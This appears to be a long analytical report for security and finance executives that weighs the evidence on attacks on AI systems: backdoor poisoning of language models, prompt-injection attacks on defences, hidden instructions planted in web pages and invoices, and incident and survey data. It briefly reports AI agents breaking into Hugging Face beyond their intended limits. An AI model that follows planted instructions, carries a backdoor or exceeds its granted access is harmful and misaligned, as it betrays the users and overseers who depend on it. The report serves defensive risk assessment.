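Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much training data an attacker must control to plant a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the trained model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

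A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller data set). The fine-tuning result is closer to the insurer's situation, since the company might fine-tune a model on past claims.

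Anthropic noted that producing gibberish does little harm, and that nobody yet knew whether the same number of documents would suffice for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. The main obstacle for attackers is getting their documents into the training data, and the experiment skipped that step. A CISO can use the study to answer the objection that poisoning takes too much data, but it includes no estimate of how many attackers could place those documents.

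Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned the initial training data of three small models, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so for 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a buyer's usual acceptance tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

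However, the 0.1% share that Hu and colleagues poisoned came to about 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time with roughly 500,000 tokens, but the 92.7% figure does not apply at that level. An insurer that buys its model from a large developer can do little about such a backdoor except question the supplier and limit what the agent may run. It has more control over the claims data it uses for fine-tuning.

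### Defences against attackers who adapt

Vendors and researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests, and attacked them with methods that changed after each failure. Some attacks came from programs that revised each attempt based on its result, and others came from people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% on a standard test to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens inputs, did better than the other filters but still let through 71% of attacks. On a selection of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human contestants together succeeded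 in all of them.

These rates are a poor guide to the resources an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and wrote that they were not studying how hard any particular defence was to break. They still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A finance chief who hears that a filter failed in 90% of tests shouldn't conclude that it would stop only a tenth of the attacks the company receives.

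Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, show why the length of a test matters. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells such testing. They gave a chatbot three secrets to keep and had an AI attacker make ten attempts per round, learning from the replies. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. Five of them, including written security rules and a filter on incoming messages, later had what the testers rated a critical leak, the earliest in round 39 and the last in round 277. In most of these campaigns, the breakthrough came suddenly after a long run of near-failures.

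An output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's hidden instructions had no recorded leaks in repeated tests. But the scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact text, so a secret that the chatbot had spelled backwards could have got past the filter without counting as a leak.

Models have since become harder to fool. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition. The Google DeepMind team then had groups of AI agents search for new attacks and share what worked. The agents could still reliably make models follow instructions hidden in the data the models read, and all the models resisted less well as the attackers became more capable. The conditions favoured the attackers,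 because the team had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. The attackers' goals were also harmless, such as getting an agent to record a health reading while it was booking a tutoring session.

Gray Swan has also kept repeating its competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a later bug bounty that pays people to find weaknesses in agents in the form companies deploy. Test results go out of date quickly as models and attackers change, so a CISO who wants to rely on them should request money for testing every year.

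### Whether real attackers would do this

A sceptical finance chief can find support among security researchers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) argues that academic attacks have drifted away from what criminals do. A gradient shows how to alter each part of an input to push a model towards a wrong answer, and calculating it exactly requires white-box access. The attackers in the paper's phishing-detector study needed only simple image edits. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) compares the most studied attacks with the way 271 practitioners used AI. All the attacks could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that real attackers would seldom have.

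The objection about access and effort largely does not apply to indirect prompt injection. An attacker can try to fool the insurer's assistant by writing ordinary sentences in an invoice, without seeing the model's parameters or calculating anything. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable against language models and noted that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues observed that attackers prefer simple methods, which is a reason to worry more about this attack.

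The complaint about attackers' knowledge is harder to answer. Contestants in the successor competition could read the agent's conversation so far and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues say that real attackers usually know less, and they treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. A stranger sending the insurer an invoice would have to guess how its payment tool works and might never learn whether the attempt succeeded.

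An attacker can make up for some of this by practising on another model. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. The attacker can also send the same text to thousands of companies, so even a low success rate may be profitable. The objection is therefore strongest against attacks that need inside access, such as poisoning the insurer's private claims data, and weakest against attacks on an agent that reads mail from strangers.

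### Figures without their conditions

Articles that repeat such figures often leave out these conditions. A VentureBeat article for security chiefs lists 11 kinds of attack that it says "bypass every traditional security control". It gives success rates of 65%, 98%, 100%, 90% and 76.2% for various ways of manipulating language models. The 98% is for GPT-4 and the 100% is for Gemini-Pro, both long since superseded. The 90% applies only if the attacker can already insert five texts into the company's database, and the 76.2% is the highest rate across several models. For most of the rates, the list omits how many tries the attacker had, who judged success and what defences were in place. If a CISO copies the list into a budget request and the finance chief looks up the 98%, the finance chief may doubt the rest of the request too.

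Academic reviews can also misreport figures. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, report that Nasr and colleagues had an 89% success rate against PIGuard, but the original figure is 71%. They give 78% for another filter, Model Armor, but the original figure is more than 90%. Their table also includes two defences that are not among the 12 Nasr and colleagues tested. These errors don't all exaggerate the threat, but a CISO should take any important figure from the original paper.

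### Testing the company's own system

A CISO can cite published experiments as evidence that people have made systems of this kind fail. Chouldechova and colleagues say that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a success rate can help estimate v, the probability that an attack succeeds, but only for an attacker with the testers' access, knowledge and patience. It doesn't measure how often anyone will attack or what a successful attack would cost. A budget request that multiplies a published success rate by the company's largest imaginable loss omits the probability that an attack occurs.

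A red-team test of the insurer's own claims assistant has the same gap, but it should persuade the board more because the testers would attack the system the company runs, with its own filters and payment limits. This matters because a result from one setting can be a poor predictor of another. Attacks on Opus 4.6 ranged from no successes in 200 attempts in one setting to a 78.6% success rate in another. The testers could also report the outcome in business terms, for example that a forged invoice obtained approval for a $9,000 payment on the fourteenth try. The finance chief would still have to judge how likely such an invoice is, but would have evidence that the weakness exists.

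The test can help the company decide what to buy. If the testers repeat the successful attack with each proposed control in place, the CISO can request the one that stopped it. They may find that a lower payment limit works as well as an expensive filter. They can also record how many hours the attack took to roughly estimate the attacker's costs, which Böhme and Moore's defender had to guess.

A finance chief may suspect that testers hired by the CISO were bound to find something. It helps if the two executives agree beforehand on the goal, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and what to conclude if every attempt fails. If 200 attempts all fail, and the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least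 once. The CISO could cite this to ask for a longer test, while the finance chief could reasonably spend the money on a weakness that somebody has already demonstrated.

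## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

To judge how likely a forged invoice is to reach the insurer's claims assistant, a CISO has to turn to records of past attacks. People with hostile intent have tried several kinds of attack on AI systems, and some have obtained something valuable. The records are much less useful for estimating how often this happens.

### Instructions planted on web pages

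Anyone can download web pages in bulk, so they are the easiest place to look for indirect prompt injection. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. Google's analysts first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used the company's Gemini model to check whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed what was left. These later steps were needed because most of the first matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

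Most of the genuine cases were mild. Some site owners hid jokes that told AI assistants to change their tone, or requests to add useful context to a summary. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Several tried to keep AI readers away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data or make an agent delete every file on its user's computer. Google's analysts found little sophistication in these malicious cases, and no significant use of the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025.

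The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots, the largest of which hold 50% more pages than the smallest. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* and SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* repeat the 32% figure, but both report Google's scan, so they give a CISO no independent evidence of the increase.

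In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted instructions meant for AI systems in online content. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, roughly 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system. In the Common Crawl data, such text appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

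It would be a mistake to present the 15,387 as attacks. About 4,100 of the instructions told AI systems not to reuse personal details or copyrighted text. Another 3,100 or so were there to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. The largest group, about 8,900, tried to spoil the output of AI systems, mostly by demanding nonsense such as random numbers, and about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. (Some instructions fell into more than one group.)

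The cases that should worry the insurer are much rarer. Only 13 instructions were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions, and 157 contained commands for actions such as deleting a database, together about 1% of the total. Khodayari and colleagues concluded that both groups were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which may have access to customer data and internal systems, as the insurer's claims assistant does.

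Much of this text is older than the recent publicity. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and found that about two-thirds of the copies from October 2024 already contained planted instructions. That same month, Brauchler told CISOs that many threats to AI systems had yet to appear in the wild.

Security companies have also searched the data their products collect, and they describe the results in stronger terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, called indirect prompt injection "no longer merely theoretical". The team identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the injected instructions. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

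The 14.2% is far above the roughly 1% in the academic study, but the two samples came from different places, and Unit 42 did not publish the total behind its percentages. Unit 42 also rated each attack's severity by the harm it would do if it worked, so a web page with a hidden comment telling AI systems to delete their databases counts as "critical" even if AI systems are very unlikely to obey it.

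### Whether any system obeyed

None of these searches found an AI system following a planted instruction or traced a loss to one. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani asserted that "a real-world action executes" in all ten cases, but the evidence for each is a page with text on it. One page contains a request for an API key (a password that programs use) and an instruction not to "spit out the flag". Contestants in hacking puzzles search for flags, so the page may well be part of such a puzzle. Another page contains instructions for AI systems not to answer questions about it and to write a poem about corn.

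The most alarming of the ten contains instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 had already described the same website, so a CISO who added the two companies' findings would count it twice.

Hostile intent is clearest in a scam that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. A web page offered "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. Its code hid 24 attempts to persuade an AI advertising reviewer that the page had already passed review. Whoever built the page wanted to deceive customers and expected an AI system to check it. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an advertising reviewer in use.

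To test whether planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions they had found, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Closed-source models followed it in only 5 of 800 runs. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and then followed it.

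Across all the models, attacks succeeded in 3.9% of runs when the model received plain text, compared with 1.1% when it received either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as displayed. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was invisible to human readers. The HTML result is less reassuring than the snapshot result because a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly when a page was too long for the model, compared with 3.5% of snapshot runs. If the insurer's software strips incoming invoices to plain text before the claims assistant reads them, changing that step might be an inexpensive control. However, the experiment covered only summaries, so the insurer would have to test the change on an assistant that can approve payments.

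The searches are also more likely to miss careful attackers than careless ones. They matched known phrases, mostly in English, on pages that anyone can open. An attacker could use unfamiliar wording, post behind a login, or show the instruction only to visitors that appear to be AI agents. Most of the insurer's invoices arrive by email, which web searches do not cover.

### Researchers' demonstrations and criminals' messages

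News stories about attacks on AI assistants often describe work by researchers who found a weakness and reported it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) covered four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Those results belong with the laboratory evidence, although one of the targets was a product that people use, Anthropic's browser assistant Claude for Chrome.

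EchoLeak is probably the best-known flaw of this kind. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data from its user's messages and files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is strong evidence of a serious weakness in a widely used assistant, but it is not a recorded crime.

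A case at the Dutch bank Bunq is closer to the insurer's business. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their company, Blue41, which sells security for AI agents. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a personalised phishing message inside the banking app. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

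Bunq has more than 20 million customers, and anyone who can send one of them money can write in that field. Blue41 found the weakness and helped the bank deal with it, so the case also counts as a demonstration. The most useful detail for a budget request is the price of an attempt, because Böhme and Moore's model depends on what each attack costs the attacker. The bank transfer cost two cents, although working out the right wording would have taken skilled people some time.

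Criminals seem to have taken up indirect prompt injection during 2026. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text that pushed AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

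*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud campaign that closely resembles the forged repair invoice in the insurer's example. The email security company Sublime Security saw the campaign on 22 October 2026. The senders posed as a cybersecurity company, billed their targets about $88,000, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They typically wrote to a company's financial controller in the name of its co-founder or chief executive, and added an invented email thread to make the request look routine. The messages also contained an instruction for AI systems that summarise or act on email, hidden in tiny white text and written in characters that email programs do not normally display.

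A CISO can accurately tell a board that this campaign was an attempt by real attackers. A finance chief would want to know whether any AI system acted on the hidden text and whether anyone paid as a result. The criminals were already sending people false invoices, so adding the hidden instruction took almost no extra effort.

### Coding tools and stolen models

Some attackers have had more success targeting the tools and files around AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* summarises a report that Google's threat analysts published on 8 September 2026. The analysts tracked a criminal group they call UNC6780, which tampered with software on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, public libraries where developers download ready-made components.

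UNC6780's malware steals access tokens from the memory of machines that build software automatically. The group can use those tokens to publish altered versions of genuine components that still pass automated trust checks. The malware also places files in hidden folders that AI coding assistants use, where developers are unlikely to notice them. Google Cloud explains that these assistants can run commands they find in a project's files. Once inside a company, UNC6780 collected login details for AI tools and sold them to other criminals.

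SecurityBrief Asia, citing the same research, adds that the group used prompt injection to influence how coding assistants and AI security scanners judged its malicious code. Prompt injection was therefore part of a criminal operation that caused real losses, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed, since stolen tokens and altered components could have caused the damage without it.

The analysts also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, attackers stole companies' AI models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid. The victims included healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies as well as technology firms. A Chinese state group spied on AI research at medical, military and academic institutions in North America.

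An insurer with a valuable pricing model should take these thefts seriously and protect the model as it would any confidential file, since a chatbot filter would not have stopped them. Model extraction, which does not require a break-in, has also been recorded. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, includes it in an account of hostile activity, under the name distillation.

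A board is more likely to have heard about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions that break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic as cases of agents exceeding their intended limits and gaining access to outside systems. The break-in is a reason to spend money on keeping out intruders, whether people or machines. But because AI agents were the attackers, it is weak evidence about whether anyone will try to manipulate the insurer's claims assistant.

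### Databases of incidents and flaws

For an overall figure, a CISO might turn to the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, plotted the monitor's records in September 2026. They report that the number of incidents is growing, that a large share involve language models and agents, and that a significant fraction of those concern security. They also write that research on attacks has produced "relatively few documented operational incidents".

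These statements are compatible, since a small number can grow quickly. The monitor also tracks hazards, events that could have caused harm but did not. The count can rise even if the risk to each company does not, because companies have been deploying agents rapidly. To calculate a rate, the insurer would have to know how many companies ran similar assistants and for how long, which no incident database records.

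The AI Incident Database, which journalists, researchers and members of the public contribute to, covers more than security incidents. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the 1,130 incidents it held up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to particular AI vendors. Most concerned the content that AI systems produced, such as harmful or misleading answers, rather than technical weaknesses. A budget request that cited all 1,130 as attacks would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks.

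Registers of software flaws have a different limitation, because they record that a product had a weakness, whether or not anyone exploited it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives a flaw a public number so that everyone can refer to it and track its repair. EchoLeak has one, and Pustozerova and colleagues list others in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents. A CVE number can still help justify a budget, because a company that uses the product can check whether it was exposed.

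MITRE's ATLAS catalogue comes closer to recording attacks, but a technique used once gets the same "realized" mark as one used a thousand times.

### Evidence by type of attack

The table applies the four grades of evidence to the main attacks as of December 2026. It includes two attacks that depend on breaking into a company or its suppliers, because they have caused some of the clearest losses.

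| Attack | Highest grade reached | Best evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Known to have caused loss | A man in wigs got fake licences past ID.me's face check during a $2.5 million fraud | The wigs were one part of the scheme |
| Data poisoning of a chatbot that learns from users | Known to have caused loss | Microsoft had to shut down Tay | The loss was of a service, in 2016, and few products learn this way |
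| Data poisoning to plant a backdoor | Demonstrated only in tests | 250 documents were enough in a laboratory | Attackers must first get their documents into the training data |
| Indirect prompt injection | Attempted by real attackers | The invoice campaign of October 2026 and the advertising scam | None of the reports traces a loss to the injected text |
| Model extraction through queries | Attempted by real attackers | Google's analysts track distillation as a hostile activity | The targets are mainly large AI developers |
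| Membership inference | Demonstrated only in tests | Research attacks that NIST describes | A victim would have little chance of noticing |
| Theft of models or prompts through a break-in | Known to have caused loss | Extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 | Ordinary access controls are the main defence |
| Tampering with AI coding tools | Known to have caused loss | UNC6780 stole and sold login details | The role of prompt injection is unclear |

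All of these attacks have now been demonstrated, so none is in the lowest grade and a finance chief can no longer dismiss the whole subject as speculation. But the evidence is stronger for some attacks than for others. The insurer has good reason to protect its models and its developers' tools from thieves, and a reasonable case for testing its claims assistant against hostile invoices. There is hardly any evidence that criminals use membership inference, so a request for money to prevent it would have to rest on the harm it could do to customers.

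### Why the records undercount

The grades reflect what people have noticed and made public. A company may fail to notice an attack on an AI agent because the evidence disappears. An agent may read a hidden instruction, consult its memory and call several tools before it pays a false invoice. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the manipulated text may exist only briefly, before or during the task. If the insurer keeps a record of the payment but not of the text the assistant read, its investigators will see what looks like an honest mistake.

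Longer attacks are even harder to document. Someone could plant false information in an agent's memory a little at a time, and a company that deletes its logs after six months may lose the record of the early steps before it suspects anything. A compromised agent might also alter the logs itself.

Companies that do notice an attack have no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. They propose recording details such as the agent's messages, the data it read, the tools it used and how much freedom it had to act alone. Without such details, a database editor cannot easily tell whether two companies suffered the same attack. Incidents may also be misclassified. If a financial controller had paid one of the October invoices after reading a misleading AI summary, the company would probably have recorded it as ordinary invoice fraud.

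A victim also has reasons to keep quiet. A report detailed enough for others to learn from could contain customers' data or reveal how the company's system works. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may under-report incidents for fear of exposing trade secrets, and that an attacker might provoke an incident to force a disclosure.

Researchers who find flaws can have trouble reporting them. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a security flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors that did address particular AI flaws often excluded some of them. Jailbreaks were eligible in only 27% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection. Even a flaw that reaches the vendor may never become public, because a vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers can fix it without asking customers to install anything, and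 so doesn't have to tell them.

Errors can inflate the public count of attacks as well as reduce it. The PayPal page appears in two companies' reports, and the incident databases include many events that involved no attacker. A CISO should therefore work out what a lack of known incidents can establish, rather than multiply the public count by an assumed factor for hidden cases.

### No incidents in 50 company-years

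Suppose the insurer is one of 25 companies that have used similar claims assistants for two years, and none has recorded an attack. The finance chief reasonably takes those 50 company-years as a sign that the risk is low.

If attacks arrive independently at an average rate of r per company per year, the chance of seeing none in n company-years is

e^(−rn)

The highest attack rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%. That rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of company-years observed. For 50 company-years it is 0.06, or 6% a year. So the clean record rules out very frequent attacks, but it is compatible with an attack on each company about every 17 years.

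That calculation assumes that the companies would notice every attack. If they would notice only a share d of attacks, the limit rises to 3/(nd). If they would notice a quarter, the limit is 24% a year, or about one attack per company every four years.

| Share of attacks noticed | Upper limit after 50 company-years | Upper limit after 500 company-years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 0.6% |
| Half | 12% | 1.2% |
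| A quarter | 24% | 2.4% |
| A tenth | 60% | 6% |

The difference can change a budget. In the earlier example, a successful attack on the claims assistant would cost $10 million. With a vulnerability of 20% and an attack rate of 6%, the expected loss is $120,000 a year, and the best amount to spend under the first Gordon-Loeb formula is only about $10,000. If the attack rate is 24%, the expected loss rises to $480,000 a year and the best amount to spend rises to about $119,000.

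The finance chief could rightly object that these are upper limits and that a rate of zero fits the record just as well. A CISO who presented 24% as the likely rate would be misusing the calculation. But the limits may be too low. Criminals often send the same message to many companies at once, so 25 companies' experiences are not 25 independent observations. The past two years may also be a poor guide to the next one if criminals have only just begun to put hidden instructions in invoices.

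Based on the table, the security chief could also make a smaller request, for money to store what the insurer's assistant reads and does and to have someone check a sample for hidden instructions. A group that notices a tenth of attacks needs 500 company-years to learn as much as a group that notices all of them learns in 50. The insurer can't make the years pass faster, but these checks could help it notice more attacks. If it still found nothing after a year, the finance chief would have a much better reason to refuse the larger request.

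## Surveys of how organisations defend their AI systems

A board that can't get a reliable attack rate may turn to surveys to see what similar companies are doing, but either side of a budget dispute can use the results. If most companies have done little to defend their AI systems, the CISO can call that a widespread weakness, and the finance chief can say that other companies have found better uses for the money.

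### Interviews before generative AI

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems. The interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government.

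All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that answered clearly about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which is correct only if the three government bodies that gave no clear answer also lacked the right tools. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

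Many security analysts assumed that companies such as Google and Facebook had already hardened the machine-learning toolkits they published. One organisation that rented its machine learning from a cloud provider expected the provider to make it robust. A company that believes its supplier has solved the problem has little reason to budget for it.

### What 139 practitioners had seen

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) used an anonymous 32-question questionnaire to reach more people. The researchers started with their own contacts, then joined online communities for machine-learning practitioners and sent direct messages, which worked better than posting on social media. The 139 participants were unpaid.

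Most of the respondents built or studied models for a living, and only about a third reported any knowledge of security. Up to 35 were academics with no industry experience. The answers therefore describe what people who work with models had noticed, and a CISO at the same company might have answered differently.

Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their AI work. Respondents mentioned attacks specific to machine learning 21 times and other security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, 35 times. Eight mentions were about the difficulty of explaining risks to other people, including "convincing stakeholders of the risks".

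Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said they had already experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system. The table sorts their descriptions of the most serious case.

| What the respondent described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another attack not specific to machine learning | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents (3.6%) described attacks specific to machine learning, and even that may be an overcount. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents who reported them doubted they were deliberate. In the most detailed poisoning case, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

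A CISO would be misreporting the survey by telling a board that 17% of practitioners have seen an attack on an AI system. The 3.6% covers any past experience, so it isn't an annual rate. It could also be too low, since some of the nine unclear answers may have been about real attacks.

### Defences and past attacks

Grosse and colleagues also asked which of seven security practices each organisation used for its AI systems: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, human review, incident response and security testing. They then tested whether four factors, including AI maturity, predicted how many of these practices an organisation used. AI maturity ranged from evaluating possible uses of AI to having had models in production for more than five years.

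| Factor | p-value |
|---|---|
| AI maturity | 0.004 |
| Number of past circumventions | 0.012 |
| Estimated risk of an attack in the next 12 months | 0.013 |
| Company size | 0.87 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none existed. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the number of defences rose with the first three factors but not with company size. The size result can't show whether a company with 50,000 employees does more than one with 600, because the largest category was "more than 500 employees".

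The link with past circumventions is consistent with companies paying for defences after an attack, as Böhme and Moore's defender does. But the survey collected all its data at one time, so it does not show whether the circumventions or the defences came first. The defences may have come first, because a company that already tests its models and investigates incidents is more likely to notice a circumvention. A valuable or exposed system could also attract both attackers and defensive spending.

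The survey counted practices but did not record their cost. A page of written guidelines therefore counts as much as a team of testers, and a company could add two or three practices without increasing its budget.

Organisations whose practitioners expected an attack had more defences, even after the analysis controlled for past circumventions. This is more encouraging for a CISO because some companies may add defences because they expect an attack, although working on defences may also make people more aware of the risk. About half of the respondents rated the risk as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

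### Why practitioners dismissed attacks

Grosse and colleagues briefly described each attack without naming it, then asked respondents how relevant it was to their work and why. The table shows the main reasons respondents gave for calling an attack irrelevant and how many times each occurred.

| Attack | Reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Outsiders can't reach the training data (14); it doesn't fit our use of AI (9); no attacker would bother (8) |
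| Evasion | Attackers can't reach the input data (11); it doesn't fit our use of AI (10); no attacker would bother (7) |
| Membership inference | It doesn't fit our use of AI (10); the data are not sensitive (9); outsiders can't query the model (3) |
| Model extraction | It doesn't fit our use of AI (13); outsiders can't query the model (7); it is hard to do (4) |

Many of these reasons were sensible. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, and another's models changed so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. A finance chief who raises such an objection deserves an answer specific to the system in question. At the hypothetical insurer, the argument about access does not hold for evasion or poisoning, because claimants supply the photographs and claims data that its models use.

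Some answers were less reliable. Five people who dismissed evasion talked about training data, which evasion does not change. Grosse and colleagues also included an invented threat, tampered training data that would delete a model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern. Surveys that report only how many people are "concerned" about an attack can count people who don't understand it.

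The answers also predate the spread of language-model agents, and the questionnaire did not cover prompt injection. The argument that outsiders can't reach the input data is much weaker for an assistant that reads emails from outsiders.

### Whether time and money hold defences back

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, set out to examine what affects the adoption of defences. One of their hypotheses was that time, ethics and money are important, and another was that accuracy, time and model performance are.

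For the industry part of the study, the researchers ran a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals, recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. About two-thirds said security practices would most affect the model's accuracy, and the rest were split equally between time and overall performance. Among non-technical factors, respondents rated ethics highest, convenience second and money last.

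Kakkad and colleagues call these answers "consistent" with both hypotheses, but they did not test the hypotheses statistically or compare companies that had adopted defences with those that had not. The non-technical question covered ethics, money and convenience, but not time. People may also rate ethics above money in a survey and still lose a budget dispute over cost.

The study therefore can't show whether more money would lead to more defences. The answers about accuracy suggest that a CISO may face objections from the team that owns a model if a control makes the model less accurate. Respondents' concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. This is only weak evidence that model builders and security staff see the risk differently, because there were 12 respondents and several such tests.

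### Controls in use in 2026

Recent surveys of CISOs show more activity than Kumar and colleagues found, though much of it is on paper. The security research and advisory firm IANS worked with the recruitment firm Artico Search to survey 113 CISOs for its report *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026).

| Measure | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Separate AI policy | 66% |
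| Register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Logging and monitoring of prompts | 31% |
| Inventory of non-human identities (accounts that software uses) | 21% |
| Detection of and defences against prompt injection | 19% |
| AI-specific red-teaming | 16% |
| Filtering of AI outputs | 15% |
| Non-human identities included in access reviews | 14% |

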